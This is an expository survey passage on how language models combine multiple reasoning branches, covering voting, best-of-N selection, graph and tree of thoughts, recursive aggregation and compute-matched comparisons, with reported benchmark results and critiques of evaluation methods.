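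Majority voting can discard a correct minority answer, and the loss can become permanent if a model learns from the vote. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on problems without an answer key by treating its own majority answer as correct. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes correct answers that start out as a competitive minority and then disappear because standard training rewards only the majority. The paper proposes giving a small reward to any other answer that gets at least about a quarter of the votes.

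### Selecting a branch by score

Selection can succeed with only one good branch, if the scorer gives that branch the highest score. The usual version, best-of-N, samples N branches, scores each separately and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, trained to give good answers high scores.

A large reward model can do worse than a plain vote. On the 2025 AIME, Zhao and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter reward model to pick the highest-rated of eight solutions and were right 40.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a plain vote. When Qwen answered without its long reasoning, the reward model did better, scoring 26.3% on the 2024 AIME compared with 18.1% for the vote. Scorers seem to help more when the solutions are weak, as the team had expected.

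A reward model that rates solutions one at a time can't compare them. *GenSelect* (2025) describes a method in which a reasoning model reads summaries of all the candidates and replies with the number of the best one. The method leaves out the full reasoning because early tests found no significant benefit from including it. This gives the model much less to read, but it can only compare what the summaries mention.

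Having a model read all the answers doesn't guarantee a better choice. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that prompts a model to pick the answer most consistent with the others. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, the method got 19.5% of a set of competition problems right, compared with 33.7% for a single chain and 48.8% for an ordinary vote.

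Training helps a model choose the right solution. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to select solutions, using problems that it solved no more than half the time. Each training prompt held 2 to 16 candidate solutions, of which at least one and at most half were right, and the model earned a reward for choosing a right one. The table shows the results for choosing among eight solutions. The last column covers LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

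| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 37.9% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
| Vote | 52.6% | 25.0% | not possible |
| Selector, untrained | 38.3% | 26.7% | 34.7% |
| Selector, trained on mathematics | 54.2% | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Larger selector (8 billion parameters), untrained | 55.4% | 38.8% | 41.2% |
| At least one solution right | 60.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% |

Each contest has only 30 problems, so the trained selector's lead over the vote on the AIME means little. On the HMMT, the selector leads by 11 points, and the vote did no better than a single solution. Even there, the selector missed about a third of the cases where a correct solution was available. The last row is the ceiling for any selection method, because a selector can't return a correct solution that isn't among the candidates.

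### Graph of thoughts: merging the parts of an answer

Voting and selection only make sense for rival branches. Part branches, such as the sorted pieces of a list, have to be combined, and Besta and colleagues built graph of thoughts mainly for this case. They define three operations:

- Generate takes one thought and has the model write k new ones from it.
- Refine has the model rewrite a thought, which the graph shows as an arrow from the thought to itself.
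- Aggregate takes k thoughts and has the model write one new thought from them.

As in a tree search, the program also scores thoughts and can keep the h best.

The user arranges these operations in advance in a fixed plan called the Graph of Operations. During the run, a parser extracts the useful part of each model reply, such as a sorted list, and the program adds it to the Graph Reasoning State, which holds the thoughts and their scores. The scores determine which thoughts go forward, but they can't change which operation comes next. If two thoughts contradict each other, the program checks them only if the user planned a step for it.

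Users can also delete thoughts to save room in the prompt, and Besta and colleagues make users responsible for keeping these changes "consistent". In their example, this means not deleting a thought that doesn't exist. It doesn't require the remaining thoughts to agree.

#### A small merge sort

Suppose a program has to sort the list 3, 1, 2, 1. It splits the list into 3, 1 and 2, 1, and the model sorts these into 1, 3 and 1, 2. The program then prompts the model to merge the two sorted pieces, and the model replies 1, 2, 3.

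The error score for this reply is X + Y. X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, which is 0 here. For Y, the program counts how often each digit from 0 to 9 appears in the input and in the reply, then adds up the differences. The input has two 1s and the reply has one, so Y is 1 and the error is 1. The reply 1, 1, 3, 2 would also have an error of 1, because it has the right digits but one pair in the wrong order. If the plan asks for several merges and one of them produces 1, 1, 2, 3, the program keeps that one because its error is 0.

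A list of digits has an error of 0 only if it is correctly sorted, and the program can calculate the error from the input alone. Besta and colleagues' published code calculates this error and tests the list against the correct answer in separate operations.

The scorers in the other three tasks are more problematic. Two of them use the correct answer. When the task is to find the numbers that two sets have in common, the score counts missing, extra and duplicate elements by comparison with the true intersection. When the task is to count how often each country appears in a text, the score is the difference from the correct counts. A few lines of code could compute the intersection from the input, but the correct country counts would not be available for a new text. Results that rely on such a score to pick thoughts show how well the method works with a perfect evaluator, and probably overstate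 what a user would get.

The last task is to merge several overlapping non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts to keep information secret. Here the model itself scores the merged contract, rating it three times from 0 to 10 for how little it repeats itself and three times for how much of the original information it keeps. The program averages each set of ratings and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The harmonic mean falls closer to the lower number, so averages of 8 and 4 give 5.3, not 6.

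Neither rating measures consistency. Suppose one contract requires secrecy for two years and another for five. A merged contract with both clauses repeats nothing and loses nothing, so it could get full marks. A merged contract that kept only the five-year term would have lost a piece of information and could score lower. A model might notice the conflict and lower its ratings anyway, but it isn't asked to.

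#### What the experiments showed

Besta and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 because of their budget. They ran 100 inputs per task, or 50 for the contracts. They compared graphs with two kinds of tree, one that generated many candidates per round and a usually cheaper one with fewer candidates but more rounds.

On lists of 128 digits, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the more expensive tree's, and the graph cost over 31% less. Compared with the cheaper tree, the graph's median error was about 69% lower on 128 digits and 61% lower on 64, but the gain on 32 digits was negligible. On 64 digits, the graph also made 65% fewer errors than a chain of thought and 83% fewer than a direct answer, though it cost much more than either.

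The pattern fits the team's explanation that splitting a long list leaves pieces the model can sort correctly, and that merging two sorted lists is easier than sorting one long list. The trees had to work on the whole list at once, so the comparison tests splitting and merging together. It is good evidence for that combination on long inputs, but weak evidence about merging thoughts that make claims, since three of the four tasks involve only digits, sets and counts.

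Splitting also adds overhead, because every prompt repeats the same worked examples. In the country-counting task, cutting the text into more passages made this overhead significant until the team shortened the examples too.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues explain what a graph adds in general by comparing methods on two measures. Latency is the number of arrows from the start to the final thought, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. The volume of a thought is the number of earlier thoughts that lead to it along a path of arrows.

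A tree that extends three levels below its root, with two successors for each thought above the last level, has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 thoughts. The program can then merge the eight leaves in pairs, merge those results in pairs, and merge the last two, which adds seven thoughts.

| Arrangement | Thoughts | Latency | Volume of a final thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| Seven separate chains of three thoughts, from one start | 22 | 3 | 3 |
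| The tree | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| The tree, merged back into one thought | 22 | 6 | 21 |

The chain's answer draws on every earlier thought, but the chain is slow. The separate chains and the tree are fast, but each of their answers draws on only three earlier thoughts. The merged tree's answer draws on all 21 and takes only six steps. In a merged tree with N thoughts and k branches at each point, latency (the number of steps to the answer) grows like the logarithm of N to base k, and volume (the number of earlier thoughts the answer draws on) grows like N.

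Volume counts the thoughts that could have influenced the answer, but it doesn't measure whether they did or whether anything checked them against each other. In the merged tree, the model reads only two thoughts when it writes the last one, and the others reach it only through earlier merges. If two tips on opposite sides of the tree contradict each other, the model can compare their claims only in that last step, and only if both survived the earlier merges. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the volume, since 21 thoughts form 210 pairs. A large volume therefore helps when the thoughts fit together, as sorted lists do, but can cause trouble when they don't.

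### Writing a new answer from rival solutions

Synthesis can also merge rival branches, and a contradiction between them can then be useful. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, that takes the theory exam of the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students. For each part of the exam's second problem, the agent samples four solutions, merges them in pairs, and then merges the two results. For each merge, it prompts the model to review two solutions, find any errors and write a correct solution. For the other two problems, the agent uses fewer solutions and a separate component that takes measurements from the figures.

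Huang ran the agent five times on each problem, graded the merged solutions by hand and gave them all full marks. Before merging, 5 of the 20 solutions to each of two parts of the second problem were wrong because of an extra minus sign, which turned a force that pushes a mass away from the centre into one that pulls it back. Whenever the model merged a solution with the right sign and one with the wrong sign, it kept the right sign.

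Huang's explanation is that it is easier to find the wrong solution among two that conflict than to decide whether a single solution is wrong. Suppose that each raw solution is wrong a quarter of the time, independently, and that a merge is right whenever at least one of its two inputs is. Merging four solutions then fails only when all four are wrong, or 1 time in 256. A vote over the same four, with ties settled by a coin toss, would fail about 16% of the time. A lighter agent that merged only two solutions would fail 1 time in 16 on each part of a two-part problem, and get both parts right about 88% of the time. Huang's rough guess for such an agent was a 90% chance of full marks on the whole problem.

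The exam took place in July 2025 and Google released the model in February 2026, so the model may have trained on the answers, though the raw errors suggest that it had not simply memorised them. This is one exam with one grader, but the model did resolve contradictions in plain text, without a record of claims. The conditions were favourable because the two solutions answered the same question and the conflict was over a sign that appeared in both. If all the solutions had the same wrong sign, the model would have no conflict to resolve when merging them.

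### Merging again and again

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, repeat the merge many times on a pool of solutions:

1. Sample N solutions to the problem. This is the first pool.
2. Draw K solutions from the pool at random, and prompt the model to write an improved solution from them. Do this N times.
3. Replace the pool with the N new solutions, and go back to step 2.
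4. After T rounds, return a solution from the pool at random.

They compared this method with others on Qwen3-4B, another small open model, using N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. The vote used 160 samples to match the number of solutions that the ten rounds produce. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
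| One solution | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| One solution, revised ten times | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Vote | 68.3% | 35.0% | not possible | 48.2% |
| One round of merging | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Ten rounds of merging | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Ten rounds scored higher than the vote on both contests, but the vote scored slightly higher on the multiple-choice questions, where answers are easy to count. The comparison is not quite equal, because merging also requires the model to read four solutions for every one it writes. With Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper Google model, ten rounds raised the score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%.

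The team also tracked how often the pool contained at least one correct answer. On the two contests, this share stayed roughly constant from round to round, while the share of correct solutions within the pool rose towards it. Merging therefore mostly spread correct answers already in the pool and seldom produced one when every solution was wrong. On the programming problems, the share of pools with at least one correct answer fell by 6 to 8%, so merging sometimes removed every correct program from a pool.

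Earlier work found that synthesised answers often just copy one of the inputs, which makes synthesis look a lot like selection. This is partly why Toshniwal and colleagues chose to train a selector. A selector is also simpler to train, because a program can check every candidate beforehand, whereas each synthesised answer needs a new check.

Training can also improve synthesis. When Zhao and colleagues prompted Qwen3-1.7B to merge eight solutions without training it for the task, it did slightly worse than a vote on both years of the AIME and slightly better on both years of the HMMT. They then trained it on sets of solutions whose most common answer was wrong, mixed with some easier sets, and rewarded it for reaching the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and from 27.9% to 32.1% on the 2025 HMMT, beating the vote on both. The gains were largest when the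 most common answer had few votes, and when it had many, the trained model did about as well as the vote. Training only on the sets with a wrong majority gave 46.1% on the 2025 AIME, hardly better than no training, presumably because the model also has to learn when to keep the majority answer.

### When rival answers become parts

When the answer to a question is a list of findings, each branch may find some of them, so there is more to combine than in a mathematics problem with one answer. *KARL* (2026), a report from the data company Databricks, describes a model trained to search collections of documents. The model runs several times in parallel on the same question, then receives the final answers, without the reasoning behind them, and merges them into one. It can run more searches while it merges.

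One of the tests, PMBench, has 57 questions about a company's internal notes, such as which customers raised a particular concern. The answers contain about ten facts on average. With five parallel runs, the merged answer was better than each of them 23.7% of the time, which a vote or a selector could never do. The average score on PMBench rose from 35.7 for a single run to 44.8 with three runs, 47.8 with ten and 49.0 with twenty. Some of the gain may come from the extra searches, although the model took only about two turns to merge on this test.

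On a different test, where each question asks for a single name, voting did better than merging. The Databricks team trained a separate scorer to guide each search and weight the votes. A weighted vote over the runs scored 70.4, higher than merging scored with any number of runs. It also beat a plain vote and picking the highest-rated run.

When a model merges lists from branches that each tried to answer the whole question, it treats each list as part of the answer, so the merged list can contain conflicting claims. For example, one branch may report that a customer objected to the price and another that the customer was happy with it. The merging model receives both claims but not the notes they came from, so it has to search again to find out which is right.

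### Keeping the steps that branches share

CRAFT, a method by Ling and colleagues, merges reasoning chains at the level of single steps. The model writes five chains for a problem. A program finds the words that recur across them and removes steps that contain unusually few of those words. The model then turns each chain into a graph, with steps as points and logical links as arrows, and the program combines the five graphs and drops links with too little support. Finally, the model writes one new chain that follows the combined graph in order.

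CRAFT amounts to a vote on steps, with a record of which step depends on which. With GPT-5.4-nano, it got 63.2% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary vote, 47.7% for a tree of thoughts and 44.1% for a single chain. Self-aggregation got 43.5%, about the same as a single chain, so the gains that Venkatraman and colleagues found don't appear in every setting.

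CRAFT gets much of its gain without merging. In a separate set of runs on OlympiadBench, it scored 60.6% with five chains and 58.1% with only one, compared with 44.1% for the plain chain. Most of the gain seems to come from turning a chain into a graph and rewriting it from there. On a set of logic puzzles, one chain did slightly better than five.

Ling and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, and that their method can amplify an error when many chains share it. Voting on steps has the same problem as voting on answers. If four chains assume that a function is continuous and the fifth shows that it isn't, the program is likely to remove the fifth chain's step because its words are rare, leaving no trace of the disagreement.

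## When branching beats simpler methods at the same cost

A tree or graph of thoughts uses many times more tokens than a single chain, and extra tokens usually raise accuracy even when they only go toward a majority vote among separate chains. A tree may therefore beat a single chain only because of the extra tokens. To test whether branching itself helps, researchers have to compare the tree with a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

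Many published comparisons don't settle whether branching beats simpler methods that use the same number of tokens. In *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Lian and Li (2025) had a model try each problem in two different ways, check the attempts against each other, and join their steps into a graph, from which a program picked the most likely answer. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, this scored 96.5% on GSM8K, compared with 92.0% for self-consistency, a vote among five chains. But the graph method sampled each of its two approaches four times, then made more calls to check the results and build the graph. A vote that used as many tokens might have closed some of the gap.

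### What to count

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to measure a method's budget: model calls, total tokens, and price. Calls are easy to count, but one call may return a single label and another a page of reasoning. Researchers also count them differently. For tree of thoughts on the Game of 24, Yang and colleagues list 13.7 calls per game, whereas Sel and colleagues measured 109.1.

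Wang and colleagues prefer to measure cost in total tokens, the tokens the model reads (input) plus those it writes (output). Price weights the two differently. In August 2023, for example, OpenAI charged twice as much per output token as per input token for GPT-4.

Input tokens matter because trees, graphs and merges make the model reread its own output. Suppose a question takes 500 tokens and each chain takes 300. A vote over ten chains uses 10 × 800 = 8,000 tokens. If the model then reads all ten chains and writes a merged answer, it reads another 3,500 tokens and writes another 300, bringing the total to 11,800. A fair comparison for this merge is a vote over 14 chains, which uses 11,200. Some providers charge for the prompt only once when they return several samples of the same question. In that case the ten chains and the merge are billed as 7,300 tokens, enough for a vote over 22 chains.

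### Repeated sampling as the rival

Wang and colleagues gave each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and tested it on 100 questions from each of five sets, covering mathematics, everyday knowledge and questions that need facts from several documents. Besides self-consistency, they tried these strategies:

- In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model read each other's answers and revise their own.
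- In Reflexion, the model judges its answer, writes down what went wrong and tries again.
- Plan-and-solve prompts the model to plan before it starts.
- Least-to-most breaks a question into easier ones.
- Progressive-hint prompting feeds earlier answers back as hints.

Self-consistency matched or beat nearly all of the other methods at the same budget. The exception was HotpotQA, where questions draw on several documents. There, debate and Reflexion did about as well as self-consistency, and plan-and-solve did better when combined with voting over its own answers.

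In the first round of a debate, six copies of the model answer independently, which is the same as sampling six chains for a vote. In later rounds, each copy reads the others' answers, so every new answer uses more tokens, and the answers become more alike. Wang and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are, fell from one round to the next. The copies can therefore settle on the same mistake, while independent samples stay varied.

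The study had no error bars, and 100 questions are too few to tell small differences from chance. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison in July 2026 with 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Instead of setting one limit for every method, Mirzaei measured what each method actually spent and compared it with a vote at exactly that cost:

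1. Sample 16 chains for every question.
2. Draw N of them at random, take the vote, and record whether it is right and how many tokens the N chains used. Do this 200 times for each of several values of N from 1 to 16, and average the results. This gives a curve of accuracy against cost.
3. Run the other method on the same questions and count every token it writes, including criticism and discarded attempts.
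4. Find the point on the curve with the same cost, and compare the two accuracies question by question.

For example, Self-Refine has the model write an answer, then criticise and rewrite it three times. With the 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it used 1,436 tokens per question and got 83.3% right. A single chain used about 300 tokens, so four to five chains use about as many tokens as Self-Refine. Voting among that many chains got 88.1% right.

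Mirzaei tested seven methods: a single chain, plan-and-solve, Self-Refine, Reflexion, a version of Reflexion that always retries, debate, and best-of-N, where the model picks the best of its own eight samples. Only four of them were run on the largest model, for 36 comparisons in total. No method reliably beat the vote. Ten comparisons were reliably worse, and the other 26 were inconclusive. In all ten losses, the model had judged or rewritten its own work. Only two of those losses hold up under a stricter correction for running 36 tests. The design could reliably detect only differences of about five points or more, so some method may still have a small benefit.

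Reflexion can fail unnoticed because it retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked every answer correct, so it never retried, and Reflexion became a single chain with a check at the end.

These token counts include only output tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot of input. For best-of-N, Mirzaei could also reconstruct the input, and counting it widened the largest loss, on MATH-500 with the 3-billion-parameter model, from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

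Mirzaei did not test trees or graphs of thoughts, and the models tested are far weaker than the best of late 2026. But a tree that uses a model as its evaluator also depends on the model judging its own work at every step.

### Where the tree wins

Voting among chains works poorly when almost every chain fails. On the Game of 24, only 4% of GPT-4's chains were right, so the right answer seldom got enough votes to win. Wang and colleagues found that the other strategies they tried with GPT-4 on this game soon stopped improving as the budget grew. Tree of thoughts beat them by a wide margin, but only with a large budget.

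The result reversed with GPT-3.5, where the tree did considerably worse than a plain vote, even after the team rewrote the evaluator's prompt to suit the weaker model. This fits the earlier finding that a weak generator can ruin a tree search, because the search can't choose a good line of reasoning that the model never proposes.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *StyleBench*, found a similar dependence on model size across 15 open models with between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. Their version of tree of thoughts is a single prompt that tells the model to explore several branches and vote within one reply, without an outside program controlling the search. It helped mainly on the Game of 24 and the AIME, and only with models of more than 15 billion parameters. On GSM8K, plain chain of thought did best at every model size. The smaller models often stopped early with a solution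 that looked plausible but was wrong. They used no more tokens than the larger models, so they didn't fail by running out of tokens.

Later methods solved more Game of 24 puzzles. Yang and colleagues report that theirs solved all 95 puzzles in their test with 7.3 calls per puzzle, using Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One branch works forward, combining the four numbers as usual, while the other works backward from 24 to find expressions that produce it, such as 4 × 6. If the forward branch reaches a state with 4 and 6 left, a program detects the match and the puzzle is solved.

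The other scores in their comparison are harder to use because some may come from stronger models than Mistral. The 74.0% listed for tree of thoughts, for example, is exactly GPT-4's original score. The method also has to know the goal exactly to work backwards from it, which is possible in this game but not in many other tasks, such as writing an essay.

### Tuning trees and graphs without spending more

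A tree might also lose because its settings are poor. *Framework of Thoughts* is a system for running trees and graphs, with a tool that tries different settings or prompts and keeps the best. In its tests, the tuned version could not cost more than the original, so a bigger budget could not explain an improvement. The Game of 24 runs used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the original GPT-4, and the rest used GPT-3.5. Costs are per problem.

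| Method and task | Original result | Tuned result | Original cost | Tuned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Game of 24 (games solved) | 63% | 66% | 29.6 cents | 25.2 cents |
| Tree, sorting 128 digits (errors) | 18.4 | 18.2 | 15.9 cents | 15.8 cents |
| Graph, sorting 128 digits (errors) | 12.7 | 12.1 | 5.0 cents | 4.9 cents |
| Graph, merging contracts (score out of 10) | 8.4 | 8.8 | 6.9 cents | 5.9 cents |

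Tuning gained only three more games out of 100, which could easily be luck, though the lower cost suggests that the original tree wasted some computation. The tuned tree kept five states after the first round but only three after the second, and it used fewer repeated scores in the later rounds.

The difference between the tree and the graph is much larger. On the sorting task, the graph made about a third fewer errors for less than a third of the price. The tree here is close to repeated sampling, because it writes 20 attempts at the whole list, keeps the one with the lowest error, and then does the same with attempts to repair it. On this task, splitting the problem and merging the parts beat spending more on whole attempts. The tuned graph made two attempts at sorting each short piece instead of five, and 13 at each merge instead of ten, presumably because the model already sorted short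 pieces well.

For the contracts, the tool rewrote the prompt that improves a merged draft so that it asks for a "harmonized" summary. The score still measures only repetition and lost information, so the higher score does not show that the merged contracts contradict themselves less often.

*Framework of Thoughts* also lowers the cost of a search by storing the result of every call and reusing it when the same call recurs. On the Game of 24, this cut the cost per game from 29.6 cents to 16.1, because different branches, and even different games, often reach the same remaining numbers. None of these tests includes a vote, so they don't show whether the tuned tree would beat a vote at the same cost.

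### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how good an evaluator must be for tree search to be useful. A model with 13 billion parameters answered questions by writing short programs, which were database queries for the Spider and Bird datasets and Python for GSM8K. The team compared tree search with re-ranking, which is best-of-N applied to complete programs, and with iterative correction, in which the model keeps revising a complete program.

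To control the evaluator's accuracy, they simulated it with a program that compared each candidate with the known right answer and gave it a score s between 0 and 1. With probability τ the evaluator returned s, and otherwise it returned 1 − s, which swaps high and low scores. At τ = 1 the evaluator is perfect, and at τ = 0.5 its scores carry no information.

Tree search did worse than both other methods whenever τ was 0.8 or lower. At 0.9 its results improved sharply, and it began to beat them. Even with a perfect evaluator, its advantage was modest. On Spider, tree search got 76.2% right and re-ranking got 71.0%, while on the other two datasets its lead was too small to rule out chance.

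Tree search probably needs a better evaluator than re-ranking does because it relies on the scores at every step. Re-ranking uses them once, at the end, and a mistake matters only if it puts a wrong program on top. If a tree needs five correct decisions in a row and cannot recover from a wrong one, an evaluator that is right 80% of the time gets through all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% accuracy, the probability is 59%. Real trees can backtrack, but Chen and colleagues found that when a bad partial program got a high score, the search kept expanding it and hardly explored anything else.

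They then measured real evaluators by showing each one a right and a wrong program and checking whether it scored the right one higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 13 billion parameters | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown what each program returns | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

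Running the programs helped a lot on the database questions, partly by exposing programs that didn't run. Even so, with the evaluator in the last row, the tree scored 66.0% on Spider and re-ranking scored 67.0%. On Bird, the tree scored 22.7% and re-ranking 22.3%, but the tree took 263 seconds per question and re-ranking took 18. GPT-4 Turbo scored above 90% on GSM8K without running anything, but it was too expensive for the team to use in full searches.

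An evaluator can have high overall accuracy and still be useless for pruning. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers with a single "yes" or "no" and measured its accuracy separately on right and wrong answers.

| Questions | Right answers it accepted | Wrong answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% |
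| CommonsenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% |

About 93% of the GSM8K answers were correct, so an evaluator that accepted all of them would have scored almost as well as GPT-4, whose overall accuracy of 93.7% was above the 90% mark. A tree that used GPT-4 as its evaluator would keep most of its bad branches. Prompting GPT-4 to reason before judging raised its accuracy on a separate balanced sample only from 78.8% to 79.4%.

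The evaluator's task is much easier in the Game of 24, where it can try out a few sums. Wang and colleagues ran tree-of-thought prompting on 100 games with GPT-4 as the generator. It solved 76% of the games for $159.87 when GPT-4 also scored the states, and 72% for $33.53 when the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them. The better evaluator therefore added four percentage points, but the run cost nearly five times as much. Results collapsed when the evaluator pruned at random, and accuracy fell significantly when it scored each state once instead of three times.

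Mirzaei's 2026 study has newer evidence on complete answers. It compared best-of-N, in which the model chooses among eight samples, with counting votes across the same eight samples.

| Model and questions | Model chooses | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion parameters, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
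| 7 billion parameters, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Choosing was clearly worse than voting with the two smaller models, and the smallest picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time. With the largest, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that evaluators improve with size, and much stronger models may well do better than a vote. Rewriting did not catch up in the same way. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and the version of Reflexion that always retries still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below a vote using the same amount of compute.

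### The best search with a perfect evaluator

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, March 2026) proves that a search needs only one live branch at a time if its evaluator never makes mistakes.

They treat a language model as a source of random next steps. From each state, which is a partial solution, the model draws the next state with fixed probabilities, and the program may return to any earlier state and draw again. The aim is to reach a target state, such as a correct answer, in as few draws as possible on average. For a state x, O(x) is the average number of draws that the best possible strategy needs from there. If the program knows O(x) for every state it sees, the best strategy is simple:

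1. Keep one state, which at the start is the problem itself.
2. Draw a next state from it.
3. If the new state has a lower O, keep it and drop the old one. Otherwise discard the new state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the target appears.

The resulting tree is a single path with one-step dead ends branching off it. The proof works because drawing from a state doesn't use it up or change its odds, so the best state to draw from is still the best after a failed attempt. Once a better state appears, the old one can never become the best again, so the program can discard it.

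Azarmehr and colleagues show why going back matters with an example. Suppose a solution takes n steps, and at each step the model has a one-half chance of moving forward and a one-half chance of falling into a dead end. A program that can go back retries each step until it works, which takes two draws on average, so the whole path takes an average of 2n draws. A chain that can't go back has to succeed n times in a row, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a program that relies on such chains would need about 2ⁿ of them on average. For ten steps, that is 20 draws compared with about 1,000 chains.

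Self-consistency has the same weakness, since each of its chains has to get every step right by itself. This helps explain why extra chains did so little on the Game of 24, where most chains had already failed after one line.

The theorem also suggests why keeping several branches helps. The original tree of thoughts solved 45% of its games when it kept one state and 74% when it kept five. With perfect scores the extra four would be unnecessary, so they probably protect the search against the evaluator's mistakes. Keeping several branches can also save time, because a program can extend them in parallel, but the theorem is only about the number of draws.

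The theorem doesn't cover merging. In its model, every new state comes from a single earlier one, so the result doesn't rule out reaching the answer sooner by combining two branches.

Real programs have only estimates of O(x), and the effect of errors depends on their kind. If each score is the true value plus independent random noise, the program can request the score repeatedly and average the results. When the noise grows in proportion to the distance from the goal, the total computation grows roughly with the cube of that distance, which is large but manageable. If the errors are systematic, the search can fail completely. Azarmehr and colleagues constructed a case in which every score is within a small percentage of the true value, but wrong branches near the start look exactly as promising as the right one. Any program that relies on those scores needs a number of draws that grows exponentially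 with the distance.

A language model's mistakes are probably a mixture of the two kinds. GPT-4's rejection of "agend" in the crossword task was a systematic one.

Because of such errors, Azarmehr and colleagues tested a looser version than the one in the theorem. It picks its next starting point at random from all the states so far, strongly favouring those the evaluator rates close to the goal, so it can return to an older branch. The results below are for GPT-4 on the original 100 games, and the token counts include both input and output.

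| Method | Games solved | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts, five states | 74% | 19,200 |
| Caterpillar, up to 10 rounds | 78% | 14,200 |
| Caterpillar, up to 15 rounds | 81% | 15,300 |

The caterpillar solved more games with about 20% fewer tokens. It could stop as soon as it found a solution, while the tree had to finish every round. A game also counted as solved if either of two runs succeeded, which only works when a program can check the answers. On 20 crosswords, the caterpillar solved three and a tree cut down to a similar budget solved one, which is too few to show much. These results are good evidence for spending tokens on the most promising states, but they don't test the theorem directly, because the program's scores were inexact and it kept more than one branch live.

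### Prompted search and reasoning models

All of these methods use an outside program to get better answers from a model that has not learned to search, whereas reasoning models learn to search in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, compares the two approaches on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o answers without long reasoning, and the third model in the table is a small model that DeepSeek trained on examples of R1's reasoning.

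| Model | One sample | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters, trained on R1's output | 55.5% | 83.3% |

A vote over 64 GPT-4o samples solved far fewer problems than one chain from R1. The 7-billion-parameter model also easily beat GPT-4o's vote, even though it can run on a desktop computer with a good graphics card.

The gap remains when token counts are similar. On 366 problems from other 2024 contests, GPT-4o solved 24.7% and used 711 tokens per problem on average, while R1 solved 61.8% and used 8,793 tokens of reasoning. Sixteen samples from GPT-4o total about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used, yet voting over them improved its result only slightly. DeepSeek argues that independent samples can't build on each other, so a model that can't detect and correct its mistakes keeps producing wrong solutions.

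This comparison is unfair to prompted search in one respect, because it uses a vote, which doesn't steer the model while it works. A tree does, and *Framework of Thoughts* ran one in which GPT-4o solved 63% of its Game of 24 problems. But a contest problem, unlike Game of 24, has no short list of remaining numbers to score, so a tree would have to rely on the kind of judgement that GPT-4 made poorly when answers were wrong. Token counts also favour R1 because they leave out the compute used to train it, though that matters less the more questions the model answers.

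Reasoning models can still benefit from an outside program. Voting over 64 attempts at each AIME problem raised R1's score by 6.9 points, a larger gain than GPT-4o's, because R1's correct answers were common enough to win the vote. R1 solved 90.0% of the problems at least once in those attempts, which is the highest score that any method of choosing among them could reach, and the vote came within about three points of it.

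## Models trained to branch and merge

When a reasoning model such as R1 tries several approaches within one text, the failed ones stay in the text, and the model can reread them as it writes the rest. Some newer models also learn to split their reasoning into threads, which are branches that run at the same time and then rejoin. The main purpose is speed, since writing a long line of reasoning one token at a time is slow even on a computer with plenty of spare capacity.

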